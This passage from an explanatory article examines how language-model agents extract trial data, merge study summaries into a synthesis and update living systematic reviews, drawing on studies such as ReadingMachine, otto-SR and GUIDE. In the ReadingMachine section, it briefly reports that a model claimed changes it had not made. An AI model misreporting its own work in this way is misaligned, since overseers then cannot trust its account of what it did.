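The model can extract a number that is in the paper but belongs to a different comparison. In the sertraline example, the right numbers give an odds ratio of 0.39. The next table shows what happens if the model makes a single mistake.

| Mistake | Relapses with sertraline | Relapses with placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 118 | 46 of 116 | 0.39 |
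| Patients randomised instead of analysed, assuming 120 per arm | 24 of 120 | 46 of 120 | 0.40 |
| Week 26 instead of week 52 | 15 of 118 | 35 of 116 | 0.34 |
| Arms swapped | 46 of 116 | 24 of 118 | 2.57 |

If an agent swaps a trial's arms, a drug that prevents relapse appears to cause it. Cochrane advises reviewers to check that the direction of each effect matches the original report. This would catch swapped arms but not a result taken from the wrong time point, since the results at both time points favour sertraline.

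Models can also confuse a subgroup with the whole trial. Li and colleagues describe a model that entered the share of men in the whole trial (10%) in a field meant for the share in the treatment group (5%). Kosuri and colleagues try to prevent such mix-ups by first extracting the labels of each table row, such as drug and dose, and then filling in each row with a separate model call.

Tan and D'Souza tested how well models keep related items together. Average F1 was 0.70 for sample size alone, 0.26 for pairs of variables in which one predicts the other, and zero for complete results that also included the statistical method, effect size and any conditions. In 15.5% of the wrong pairs, the model found the right variables but reversed their roles. These scores may understate what a well-specified system can do, because the prompts were generic and the stated input, about 20,000 word fragments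 for each set of 9 to 11 papers, seems too short for full articles.

**Several papers from one trial.** A trial with several articles, such as ANTLER, can be counted twice even if each summary is accurate. If two papers report the sertraline trial, entering both counts its 234 patients as 468 and doubles the trial's weight in a simple weighted average. *Chapter 5* of the Cochrane handbook, by Li, Higgins and Deeks, therefore treats the study as the unit of a review and requires reviewers to link its reports.

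Removing duplicate records doesn't link papers from the same study, because the papers have different titles and often different results. *Disentangling Lung-Cancer CT/LDCT AI* (2026), a survey of research on lung scans, reports its total as a number of publications because some may share patients. A trial's registration number is a good way to link papers, and the tool Aggregator uses PubMed data to group articles that probably report the same registered trial. When the number is missing, recruitment dates, sites and sample sizes can help.

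The link between papers from the same study also has to affect how the synthesis counts the evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models gave too much credit to several papers from one trial even when they could recognise the connection. It is safer to give each study one identifier, attach all its papers to it, and have code count the identifiers. The count can still be wrong if names vary. SLIDERS left several rows for each of 16 companies because it failed to match different versions of their names.

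A summary based on an abstract instead of the full text can look complete if the schema covers only what abstracts contain. In *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, Challener and O’Horo (2026) make this criticism of a study that reported perfect extraction. The tool processed only the first 10,000 characters of each article, and its seven fields did not include effect sizes or numbers of patients.

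In the sertraline example, the full text would probably define relapse and might explain what happened to the six missing patients. The row should therefore record whether the model read the abstract or the full text. Otherwise "not in abstract" can turn into "not reported" in the synthesis, which would wrongly imply that the full text lacks the information too.

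## How are study summaries merged into one synthesis?

After extraction, an agent has a separate summary of each included study and has to combine them into one account of the evidence. Each time a model writes or rewrites this account, it may leave out a finding. If the next call includes only the shortened text, the model cannot restore that finding. Developers' methods differ mainly in how often a model rewrites each finding before it reaches the final text.

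### Five ways to merge summaries

Suppose a review includes 50 studies, with a summary of about 300 words for each.

In an **all-at-once** merge, the program puts all 50 summaries into one prompt and asks for the synthesis, so the model can compare any two studies directly. The summaries total about 15,000 words, which fits easily into a current model's context window. Output length is the tighter limit, because a 1,000-word synthesis has room for about 20 words per study.

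To merge fifty summaries in a tree, the program splits them into five groups of ten, and a separate model call merges each group into a shorter text. A sixth call merges the five texts. With more studies, the program adds levels until one text is left. The last call's input doesn't include the original summaries, so the model can't detect that a trial in the first group contradicts one in the fourth unless both group texts include the conflicting results.

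One method is to keep a running synthesis. In the first call, the model writes a synthesis from the first summary. In each later call, it receives the current synthesis and one new summary, and returns a complete new version. Merging 50 summaries this way takes 50 calls, plus extra ones to shorten the text whenever it exceeds a set length. The order of the studies matters because the early ones shape the text, and later ones can only modify it.

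The program breaks the summaries into single findings. In one call, a model proposes a list of themes, such as relapse, side effects and differences between patients. In further calls, it assigns the findings to themes in batches. A model writes prose only after this, with one call per theme. For 300 findings, batches of 50 and eight themes, the process takes 15 calls.

In the **evidence table** method, code stores the extracted values in a table with a row for each study and outcome, and calculates the totals and pooled effects. A model then writes a paragraph about each outcome from its rows, using a separate call for each one. AgentSLR similarly drafts its reports from tables and counts that code has produced. The rows need consistent names, which systems like SLIDERS produce through reconciliation. A finding is left out of the text if the table has no field for it.

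| Method | Calls in this example | What each writing call sees | How often a model writes out a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | All 50 summaries | Once |
| Tree | 6 | Ten summaries, or five merged texts | Twice |
| Running synthesis | 50 | The current synthesis and one summary | 1 to 50 times |
| Themes first | 15 | All findings on one theme | Once |
| Evidence table | 5 | All rows for one outcome | Once |

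The first three methods are also the usual ways to summarise a book, and *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) describes all three. The last two keep the individual findings in a file that doesn't change during writing, so the program can regenerate a bad paragraph from the same findings.

### How much repeated rewriting could lose

Suppose a finding in a model's input has a 98% chance of appearing in its output. In a running synthesis of 50 studies, a finding from the first study passes through 50 calls, counting the one that first writes it down, so its chance of reaching the final synthesis is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. A finding from the last study passes through only one call, so its chance is 98%. The average over all the studies is (0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98⁵⁰) ÷ 50, or 62%.

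In a two-level tree, every finding goes through two calls. If each call keeps 98% of findings, about 96% remain after both (0.98²). A running synthesis that adds ten studies at a time needs only five calls and does almost as well. The next table shows how much the results depend on the assumed 98% rate.

| Chance of surviving one call | Running synthesis, first study | Running synthesis, average | Running synthesis in batches of ten, average | Two-level tree |
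|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 97% | 98% |
| 98% | 36% | 62% | 94% | 96% |
| 95% | 8% | 35% | 86% | 90% |
| 90% | under 1% | 18% | 74% | 81% |

The calculation assumes that every finding has the same chance of being kept in every call, that losses are independent, and that a lost finding never comes back. It also uses one rate for all the methods, which favours the tree. A call that merges ten summaries must compress them much more than a call that adds one study to an existing text, so it probably drops more. Still, if the running synthesis keeps 98% of findings per call, the tree would have to keep less than 79% per call to do worse than the running synthesis does on average.

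Some findings are also more likely to survive than others. If 30 trials report that staying on the drug prevents relapse and a rewrite drops this result, it will soon appear again in the next summary. A side effect that only one trial measured won't reappear. Suppose half of the findings always survive and the other half survive each call 96% of the time, for an average of 98% per call. About 56% of the first study's findings would then reach the final text, but only 13% of the vulnerable half would. The overall loss is smaller than if every finding had a 98% chance per call, but it falls entirely on the findings whose absence a reader is least likely to notice.

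Reordering the studies only changes which ones lose detail. An agent that works through trials in order of publication would lose the most detail from the oldest.

### How much agents lose when they revise a report

No study seems to have followed individual findings through 50 rewrites of a review. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing how well five deep-research agents revise their own reports. Each question came with a list of points that experts expected a good report to cover. Before and after the revision, a model graded each point as absent, partly covered or fully covered. The table gives the share of points already in the report whose grade fell, averaged over the five agents.

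| Request to the agent | Covered points that got worse |
|---|---|
| Reflect on the report and revise it | 13% |
| Change the format | 21% |
| Add a missing point | 31% |

The agents did what the request asked more than 90% of the time in nearly every case, but they often damaged parts of the report that the request didn't mention. When the request was to add a missing point, the worst result, 39%, came from LangChain's Open Deep Research. That agent plans, searches and writes the whole report from scratch on every turn, according to *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026).

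These losses are far above the 2% per call in the calculation, but they shouldn't be put into the same formula. The test counts a fall from full to partial coverage as damage, although some of the content is still there. The agents could also see their earlier drafts, so a lost point could return. A model graded each version separately, so inconsistent grading probably explains part of the fall. An agent that searches the web again also has more reasons to change its report than one that receives a single new study summary. The models tested, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, were fairly weak by current standards. Still, the test shows that a model can follow an instruction to add something and damage the rest of the text in the process.

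By the fourth version, the agents were still damaging 20% to 30% of the points they had already covered, including some they had added at a user's request one or two turns earlier. The share of all requested additions still in the Perplexity agent's report fell from 90% after the first revision to 66% after the third.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies with two of the agents. Turning each request into a step-by-step edit plan cut the damage from about 30% to 16% for OpenAI's agent and from 26% to 14% for DR Tulu, an open-source one. Giving the revision to a separate model better at following instructions cut it further, to 11% and 10%. Agents also did less damage per revision when one request listed several missing points. This result and the calculation above both support adding studies in batches.

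### Tree and running summaries of books

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of a tree with a running summary. The researchers had models summarise 100 recently published books, averaging 190,000 tokens (word fragments). At the time, GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens, so a program split each book into pieces. Four people read the GPT-4 summaries and marked every passage that confused them, such as one where a character appears without introduction. They marked 353 errors in the tree summaries and 840 in the running ones.

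The team also had a model estimate the share of sentences without such errors. With pieces of about 2,000 tokens, GPT-4 scored 89.1% with the tree and 82.5% with the running summary. The gap was larger for Claude 2, at 91.1% and 78.6%, but it disappeared with pieces of 88,000 tokens, at 90.3% and 90.9%. An average book needs about 93 updates with the small pieces and three with the large ones, so the repeated updating probably made the running summaries incoherent.

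Readers nevertheless found the running summaries more detailed in 83% of comparisons, against 11% for the tree. This doesn't contradict the loss calculation, because a summary can be detailed and still lack most of the first chapters, and nobody checked which events each summary had left out. Even when the book was split into large pieces, Claude 2's summary of a novel about several generations of a family left out the entire first generation.

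The case for merging summaries in a tree is stronger for reviews than for books. A model that summarises chapter 20 of a story without knowing chapter 19 will misunderstand things, but a trial doesn't depend on the one listed before it. A running synthesis of studies therefore has all the disadvantages of repeated updating and little of the benefit.

### Does a long context window solve the problem?

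Current models can read all the summaries in most reviews at once, so they don't need a tree or a running synthesis. Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026), in *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, tested whether this produces better literature reviews. They chose ten questions about AI in education and retrieved up to 150 papers for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, wrote two reviews per question, one in a single pass with a long context window and one in three rounds with a short window. Two researchers split the questions and scored each review on 15 aspects, for a maximum of 75 points.

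The long-context reviews averaged 56.9 points and the short-context ones 55.4. The long-context reviews scored higher on five questions, lower on four and the same on one. With ten pairs, a difference this small is no evidence that either is better.

The raters' comments are more informative than the scores. The long-context reviews cited more papers, but they repeated themselves more and tended to describe one paper after another without connecting them. Fitting all the evidence into the prompt evidently didn't make the model combine it. Both versions left out important work, but some of it may have been missing from the two open databases that supplied the papers.

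The comparison has several weaknesses. The three rounds of the short version differ from the single pass in other ways besides the amount of text, and only a tenth of the reviews had scores from both raters. Chaudhry is affiliated with ResearchPal, which makes an AI tool for literature reviews. Above all, Chaudhry and colleagues didn't compare the reviews with a list of what the papers had found, so we can't tell from the scores which method loses fewer findings.

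### ReadingMachine: themes first, with a check for omissions

*ReadingMachine* (Morrissey, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to keep every finding. The system read documents on industrial policy (government support for chosen industries) for the charity Oxfam America. Of the 175 documents, 152 contained something relevant to the five research questions. They included academic papers, books, web pages and reports of more than 400 pages. ReadingMachine maps what a set of documents claims but does not assess the quality of studies, so it covers only part of what a systematic review does.

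The program cuts each document into pieces of about 3,500 characters. A model lists the claims in each piece that bear on the questions, each in a sentence or two. The model then rereads the whole document to find arguments that are only clear from several parts of it. This produced 17,752 findings, about a third of them from the second reading.

Next, ordinary clustering software groups findings with similar meanings. A model summarises each of the 169 groups, and another model call uses these summaries to propose themes, with rules for what belongs in each. The groups and their summaries are used only to choose the themes. The model then assigns every finding to one or more themes and writes each theme's text from the findings themselves. There were 34 themes, so each had to cover more than 500 findings on average. When a theme has too many findings to fit into the prompt, the program gives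 the model a random sample.

The program then looks for omitted findings. A model receives the text of a theme with a batch of its findings and marks the ones that the text represents. Morrissey calls the rest "orphans". Further model calls rewrite the theme to include the orphans in batches. If a batch makes the text too long for the model to output, the program sets that batch aside and later splits the theme. A model then reconsiders the list of themes, and the process repeats until the model finds nothing to improve.

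This took five rounds:

| Round | Orphans found | Themes too full to complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14,008 | 4 |
| 2 | 15,092 | 2 |
| 3 | 15,318 | 2 |
| 4 | 14,927 | 1 |
| 5 | 15,657 | 0 |

The number of orphans, findings that the check flags as missing from the text, is 79% to 88% of the number of findings. This isn't a measured rate of loss, because Morrissey deliberately made the check flag any finding that was in doubt. A finding that the text expresses in more general terms can therefore count as missing, and one that belongs to several themes may count more than once. The number doesn't fall from round to round because each round rewrites the themes and discards the previous round's insertions. Morrissey has not yet tested how many findings are still missing after the last insertion, which is the number a reader of the report would need.

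The whole run took about 14 hours and cost about $300, including $180 for the second reading of each document. Staff at Oxfam America found the result coherent and in line with what they knew of the subject. Morrissey presents this single run as a demonstration. Nobody has compared the method with a simpler one on the same documents, so there is no evidence yet that the extra steps produce a more complete synthesis.

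### Why small patches worked better than rewriting

In ReadingMachine, the model lost citations as it rewrote the themes to insert orphans, and about a third were missing from the final text. Some of the findings behind them may also have been lost, though Morrissey thinks the model more often kept the claim and dropped its source.

The first attempted fix was to give the model a list of the missing citations, with the findings they belonged to, and ask it to rewrite the theme to include them all. The model restored only about a third of them, even when the prompt explicitly required every one.

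In a full rewrite, the model has to produce readable prose and also cover every item on a list, and these goals conflict. Morrissey suspects that training leads the model to favor readability, because well-written paragraphs rarely cite a long string of sources for a general claim. The model also has to reproduce hundreds of sentences that need no change, and it can alter or drop any of them.

In the version that worked, the model wrote only a list of changes. Each change quotes a sentence from the existing text and gives either a replacement or a new sentence to insert after it. Ordinary code then finds the quoted sentence and makes the change. For example, a change to the antidepressant review could quote "Staying on the drug reduced relapse" and replace it with a version that adds a missing trial. The rest of the text can't change, because the model never rewrites it.

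The final report cited 137 of the 152 documents, so about 10% were still missing. Morrissey attributes this to patches in which the model slightly misquoted the sentence, so the code couldn't find it. A search that tolerates small differences should recover most of the missing citations. By comparison, if a third of the 152 citations were missing and a rewrite restored a third of those, about 34 would still be missing, though this comparison is rough because the figures may come from different test runs.

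Morrissey argues that the amount of text in the prompt wasn't the problem, because results improved greatly when the model received the same material with an instruction to write patches. The model failed in a similar way when it had to split themes that were too full. It kept returning the same themes and sometimes reported changes it hadn't made. Splitting worked only after Morrissey gave that task its own prompt and left the tidying up to a later call. These are one developer's observations, not a controlled experiment, but they agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that more narrowly defined edits did less damage.

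Other developers use patches for a different kind of text, the instructions that an agent follows and improves with experience. The prompt in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) lets the model replace a passage, insert text after it, or delete it. The model has to copy the passage exactly, and the passage has to occur only once, so that the code can't change the wrong place. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) avoids exact quotation by storing the text as short items with identifiers and updating only the relevant ones. A review could store its findings in the same way, so that a patch could refer to a finding by its identifier.

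Patches can't reorganise a text, so it may become hard to read after many of them. Some claims in Morrissey's report ended up with as many as 14 citations. A patch can also cite a paper for a claim that the paper doesn't support. A program still has to detect what is missing before it can request a patch.

To check the synthesis, the agent needs a complete record to compare it with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the original record separate from every summary and never letting a model revise it. In a review, that record would be the extracted rows and the papers themselves. The recommendation makes sense, but the same paper notes that there are no controlled comparisons of ways to store such records.

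### Drafts that go back to the papers

Repeated rewriting does less harm if the model returns to the sources each time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation*, built a system that does this, with three kinds of memory:

- A tree holds the outline. The system searches for papers on the topic, proposes sections based on what it finds, then searches again for each section and divides it further if it is long.
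- A "hub" for each section holds passages from its papers. The model drafts the section from these passages, then rereads the papers with the draft in hand, extracts new passages and revises. It stops when the draft hardly changes, or after a maximum of four rounds.
- A record of past feedback supplies a checklist, which a supervising agent uses to review each step.

A running synthesis also revises its text repeatedly, but each call receives only one new summary. Here, every round has access to all the section's papers, so a finding dropped from one draft can return in the next.

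The team tested the system on 20 topics in language-model research, using GPT-4.1. Their main measure was citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. They then removed one kind of memory at a time:

| Version | Citation precision | Statements fully supported by their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| One search and one outline, no tree | 88.6% | 94.4% |
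| One round of extraction and drafting, no hub | 79.0% | 97.9% |
| No feedback and revision | 80.8% | 97.8% |

Rereading the papers raised precision by about ten percentage points. Part of this gain may come from the extra model calls, since the version without the hub made fewer. Precision fell only from 89.3% to 87.9% as the reviews grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues present this as resistance to errors that build up over a long process, but two earlier systems, AutoSurvey and SurveyX, were just as stable at lower precision, near 77% and 78%. Only the simplest baseline, which retrieves papers and writes from them, got clearly worse, falling from 72% to 62%.

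On a harder set of 195 topics, the system's precision was 82.0%, compared with 87.8% for published reviews written by people. GPT-4o also rated how completely each review covered its topic. On the original topics, the full system scored 4.97 out of 5, and even the simplest baseline scored 4.40. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to distinguish good coverage from excellent coverage. The rating also measures coverage of the topic in general, and a review can cover its topic well while leaving out what half of its papers found.

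### Minority findings and disagreement

Some developers try to avoid losing information by telling the model to keep what it has already recorded. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts for an agent that updates a memory and a report after each piece of text it reads. Under the first rule for the memory, "Preserve Old Memory (Most Important)", the model must keep everything that the new piece doesn't mention, including exact numbers, names and dates, and treat the memory as a pile of facts instead of an article.

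With one model and the same kind of training, this agent scored 49.3 out of 100 on a test of research reports, compared with 45.2 for an agent that searches first and then writes. But it also used its tools 39 times per report instead of 8, so the extra searching could explain the difference. Lv and colleagues didn't test the agent without the rule. Morrissey's experience suggests that such an instruction has a limited effect, because the model left out most of the missing citations even when given a list of them.

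The prompt for the report, by contrast, forbids contradictory statements and expressions of uncertainty, and requires the model to consider replacing old information when new information conflicts with the report. This may suit a question with one right answer, such as the date of a law, but the studies in a review often disagree, and their disagreement is part of the result.

Suppose a second trial contradicts the imaginary sertraline trial by finding that the benefit is not smaller after a first episode of depression. A model that follows this prompt would probably keep only one of the two results, and the choice could depend on which trial it read last. A milder form of the same error is to write that the benefit "may vary between patients", which contradicts neither trial but hides the fact that two trials found opposite results. A reader would want to know each trial's size, length and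 definition of a first episode, since any of these could explain the difference.

Merging in a tree can hide a disagreement even without such a prompt. If the two trials are in different groups, each group's text may present its own result as settled or omit it as a detail, which leaves the last call with nothing to compare. Sorting findings by theme first avoids this because both results reach the same call.

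ReadingMachine adds two special themes. "Other" collects findings that don't fit anywhere else, so that a claim from a single document isn't lost. "Conflicts" collects claims that can't both be true, and the prompt excludes differences of emphasis. Morrissey reports that the final text describes tensions in the literature, but didn't measure how many conflicts or rare findings the themes preserved.

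An evidence table can record disagreement more directly. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a table with a row for each hypothesis and columns for supporting evidence, contradicting evidence and current confidence. After reading each paper, the agent has to state which hypotheses the paper supports or contradicts, or that it is uninformative. This is meant to prevent the agent from adding papers to its notes without updating its conclusions. The proposal comes from a position paper without experiments, so its benefit is untested.

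A small trial that finds no significant difference doesn't contradict a large one that finds a benefit, because the small trial may have had too few patients to detect it. If the agent files the small trial under "contradicts" in the table, the synthesis will report a conflict that doesn't exist. For numerical outcomes, it is safer to store each trial's effect and confidence interval and let code test whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. The model can then be given the rows for both sides and describe any disagreement the test finds.

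## How is a finished synthesis updated when new studies appear?

A review starts to go out of date as soon as its search ends. According to *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, new studies change a review's findings every 5.5 years overall, and every 2.7 years in fast-moving fields such as cardiology. Some teams therefore publish a living review, repeating the literature search and updating the review at regular intervals.

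*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a living meta-analysis of whether generative AI helps people learn mathematics. The team repeats the search every two months and publishes a new version the month after. The sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. One of the searches ranks articles by meaning, but two people code every study, so the project is a good example of what an update involves but not a test of language models.

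### The steps of an update

An agent first repeats the original search for the period since the last search. Databases often add articles weeks or months after publication, so the new period should overlap with the old one.

The agent then removes duplicates by comparing the results with every earlier record, including the rejected ones. Some duplicates have different titles, as when a preprint is later published in a journal. If a new article reports a longer follow-up of a trial that the review already includes, the agent should update the trial's row instead of adding another.

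An update that skips records found by an earlier search saves time, but it makes any wrong rejection permanent. Strohmaier and colleagues treat some exclusions as provisional, so a study excluded for missing data can enter the next version if its authors later supply the data.

New records have to meet the original criteria. This is harder to ensure if the developer has replaced the model since the last update, because two models can apply the same criterion differently. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* reports that even the same model may select different studies when someone repeats a question. A team can check for such differences by running the current model on a sample of old records and comparing the results with the earlier decisions.

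If the criteria change, the old records need screening again. For the sixth version of LLAMA LIMA, borderline cases led the team to tighten its rule on AI use in control groups, and a study included in the fifth version no longer qualified. If a rule is loosened, the rejected records need rescreening too.

The agent extracts data from the new studies using the same schema, and code recalculates the results. The agent then revises the text and records what changed. LLAMA LIMA's latest version lists five added studies, two removed ones, and a fall in the average effect from 0.57 to 0.52 standard deviations. It also lists changes in method, such as measuring the length of a teaching program in hours of use instead of calendar time. Without such a list, a reader can't tell whether a result changed because of new evidence or a new method.

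### How one trial can change the result

Suppose a review includes two trials of a drug meant to prevent relapse. The risk ratio is the risk of relapse with the drug divided by the risk with placebo. Meta-analyses usually work with its natural logarithm, which is zero if the risks are equal and negative if the drug lowers the risk. Each trial's log risk ratio, y, has a standard error, s, which measures its uncertainty.

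The inverse-variance method gives each trial a weight of w = 1 ÷ s², so precise trials count for more. The formulas are:

- pooled effect = Σ(w × y) ÷ Σw
- standard error of the pooled effect = 1 ÷ √Σw
- 95% confidence interval = pooled effect ± 1.96 × its standard error

| Trial | Log risk ratio (y) | Standard error (s) | Weight (w) | w × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.20 | 0.10 | 100 | −20 |
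| Second | −0.10 | 0.20 | 25 | −2.5 |
| Third, found in the update | +0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | +5 |

For the first two trials, the pooled effect is −22.5 ÷ 125 = −0.18, with an interval from −0.355 to −0.005. This is a risk ratio of 0.84, or a 16% lower risk of relapse, and the interval just excludes zero. Adding the third trial changes the pooled effect to −17.5 ÷ 225 = −0.078, with an interval from −0.208 to 0.053. The risk ratio is 0.93, and the data are compatible with a moderate benefit, no effect or slight harm.

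The program needed only two stored sums for this update, and it added 100 to the first (125) and 5 to the second (−22.5). The order of the trials doesn't affect the sums, but it does affect a running synthesis in prose.

This calculation assumes that all the trials estimate the same true effect. A random-effects model lets the true effect differ between trials. It estimates the variance of the true effect, τ², and adds it to each trial's own variance, s², so the weight becomes 1 ÷ (s² + τ²). Under a common method, DerSimonian–Laird, τ² is zero for the first two trials because their results are so close. Adding the third trial raises it to about 0.0085. The weights of the two large trials then fall from 100 to 54, and that of the small one from 25 to 21. The pooled effect hardly moves, at −0.079, but the interval widens to between −0.252 and 0.094.

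In a random-effects model, a new trial can change the weight of every earlier one, so keeping only two sums is no longer enough. The program has to keep each trial's effect and standard error and recalculate from those. Three trials are also too few for a good estimate of τ², the between-trial variance.

### Appending, patching and rewriting

If a review concluded that "the drug reduces relapse" and an agent only appended a sentence saying that a third trial found no benefit, the review would still state the old conclusion and would not give the new pooled result. The updater in PARIS only appends, which can leave other files out of date.

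Patching replaces the old result and leaves the rest of the text alone. It is hard to find every sentence that depends on that result. The abstract and the conclusion probably both mention it, and a phrase such as "both trials favored the drug" is wrong once a third trial is added, even though it contains no number from the meta-analysis. If the program stores the studies and outcomes behind each sentence, it can list the sentences that need checking.

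An agent that rewrites the whole review can correct all of these at once, but repeated rewriting can lose findings. Regenerating the text from the stored rows avoids this loss, but the wording may then change even where the evidence hasn't, so a person has to check everything again.

| Method | Old conclusion | Text on other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Append | Stays in the text | Unchanged |
| Patch | Corrected wherever the agent finds it | Unchanged |
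| Rewrite the old text | Probably corrected | May lose findings |
| Generate again from stored rows | Corrected | Wording may change |

It is probably best to combine these methods, so that code recalculates the results, the model writes a new paragraph for each outcome that changed, and patches update the abstract and conclusion to match. No study seems to have compared the methods on the same review.

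### Corrections and retractions

An update sometimes has to remove evidence. If a journal retracts the first trial in the example, the program subtracts 100 and −20 from its sums, which leaves 125 and 2.5. The pooled effect becomes +0.02, with an interval from −0.155 to 0.195, so there is no longer even weak evidence of a benefit. If a journal corrects a trial instead, the program subtracts the old values and adds the new ones. The program needs the trial's original row in both cases.

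The text is harder to fix. The trial contributed to the number of studies and participants, and perhaps to a claim such as "most trials found a benefit", which may not cite it by name. Adding new text can't remove these contributions, so an agent that patches the text needs to know which sentences relied on the trial.

The agent also has to find out whether any included trial has been retracted. A search limited to new records may miss a retraction because the trial's record is old. PubMed marks retracted articles, so the agent can look up every included study there at each update.

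Reviewers may find problems in a study that has no retraction notice. Strohmaier and colleagues learned that one study reported another group's data without acknowledgement, and removed it after writing to both papers' authors. They also examine studies with implausible statistics or nonexistent references, and exclude them if doubts remain and the authors don't reply.

Reviews can be retracted too. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a widely cited 2025 meta-analysis that found large benefits from ChatGPT for learning. Six days after it appeared, other researchers published a reanalysis that found substantial publication bias, which arises when studies with favorable results are more likely to be published. The journal's editors retracted the meta-analysis almost a year later, in April 2026. An agent that takes results from existing reviews therefore has to check whether those reviews have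 been retracted.

The Living Library's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* describes a proposed network of continually updated databases, each holding the findings on a broad subject. Many reviews could draw on the same database, so in principle a retraction would need to be entered only once. The researchers proposing the network worry particularly about fake papers written by AI.

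### otto-SR and the Cochrane reviews

The best-known test of language models on updates is otto-SR, which Cao, Arora and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. A user uploads the search results, and three models, all now old, process them. According to the project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.0 Flash converts the PDFs to text, GPT-4.1 screens abstracts and full texts, and o3-mini-high extracts the data.

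The team first tested separate tasks, two of them against graduate-level researchers:

| Task | Test material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, sensitivity | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening, specificity | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction, accuracy | 4,495 data points from 495 studies | 93.1% | 79.7% |
| Risk of bias, agreement | 345 studies from 12 reviews | 0.74 to 0.98 | Not compared |

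The last row gives the range of Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, for three standard checklists. AC2 can be high when most studies get the same rating.

The reference standard for screening was the original reviewers' decisions after reading full texts, so the result shows that otto-SR matched those decisions better than the graduate-level researchers did. The researchers had probably spent much less time with the criteria than the original reviewers had. The researchers' sensitivity of 81.7% is well below the 99% to 100% estimated elsewhere for pairs of screeners, though it is close to what people achieved in the review of gaze. Otto-SR's advantage could be much smaller against a different human team.

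As in other screening tests, studies that the original reviewers overlooked could make otto-SR's scores too high or too low. For extraction and risk of bias, the team corrected the original reviewers' answers through blinded adjudication, which gives a better reference standard. Even so, at 93.1% accuracy, about 310 of the 4,495 data points were wrong or missing.

The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analysis of all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane database, starting from 146,276 records. Two people reviewed every discrepancy. Otto-SR excluded a median of zero eligible studies per review (interquartile range 0 to 0.25), which implies that about nine of the reviews lost none and three lost at least one.

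In total, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. An update can add both new studies and ones the original authors overlooked, but only the overlooked studies are evidence of better screening. The first version of the preprint, from June 2025, estimated that the original authors had probably missed a median of two studies per review, according to the abstract that Price (2025) reproduced.

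With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Three changes in 12 reviews is a much higher proportion than Xu and colleagues found when they corrected extraction errors, which changed significance in 19 of 288 recalculated meta-analyses. But 12 reviews are too few for a reliable rate. According to the current version of the preprint, two people verified otto-SR's output before these meta-analyses, so the three changes came from the system and human checkers together.

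The first version of the otto-SR paper reported that the system had done about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days, with "superhuman performance". Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* that this figure is based on one year of work per review. At the 1,110 hours per review that Borah and colleagues cite, 12 reviews would take about 13,300 hours, or seven work-years. Those hours cover whole reviews, while otto-SR did only part of the work.

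Christian Cao, who leads the otto-SR project, told *Nature* that the system had updated one review in 20 minutes. Justin Clark, a researcher at Bond University in Australia, told *Nature* his main objection was that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). It didn't design the review, search for studies, assess risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. But Clark expected AI to be able to add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years.

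The current version partly answers Clark by adding the risk-of-bias test. Its abstract no longer mentions two days, 12 work-years or superhuman performance, although Cao's conference abstract from May 2026 still did. The other tasks on Clark's list are still untested. In particular, the update ended with new pooled results, so it doesn't show whether a model can revise the written review to match them.

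Outside researchers have had little chance to check the system. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a guide for librarians, describes it as unreleased as of 2026, and the guide's compiler couldn't assess it without access. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, including Cao, found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that published tests of such systems rarely include verifiable safeguards.

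### An update of a cataract guideline

*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the process, from framing the question to drafting a recommendation. GUIDE runs two agents in parallel for tasks such as searching and extraction. Experts resolve disagreements between the agents and confirm the criteria and the final recommendation.

The team used GUIDE to update one question in a 2017 guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. The question was how best to give people both near and distance vision after cataract surgery. The guideline had advised against offering multifocal lenses. A separate group updated the same question without GUIDE.

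| | GUIDE with two specialists | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Records found | 1,111 | 1,012 |
| Studies included | 27 | 25 |
| Time for screening | 55 minutes | 54 hours |
| Time for extraction | 38 minutes | 76 hours |
| Time for the whole update | 192 minutes | 23 days |

Both groups replaced the old advice with a recommendation to consider such lenses. Fifteen outside eye specialists, who didn't know where each recommendation came from, rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The average was 3.73 for GUIDE's version, 3.87 for the human version and 1.53 for the original. With so few raters, the similar scores for the two new versions don't show that they are equally good. The two groups included similar numbers of studies, but not necessarily the same ones.

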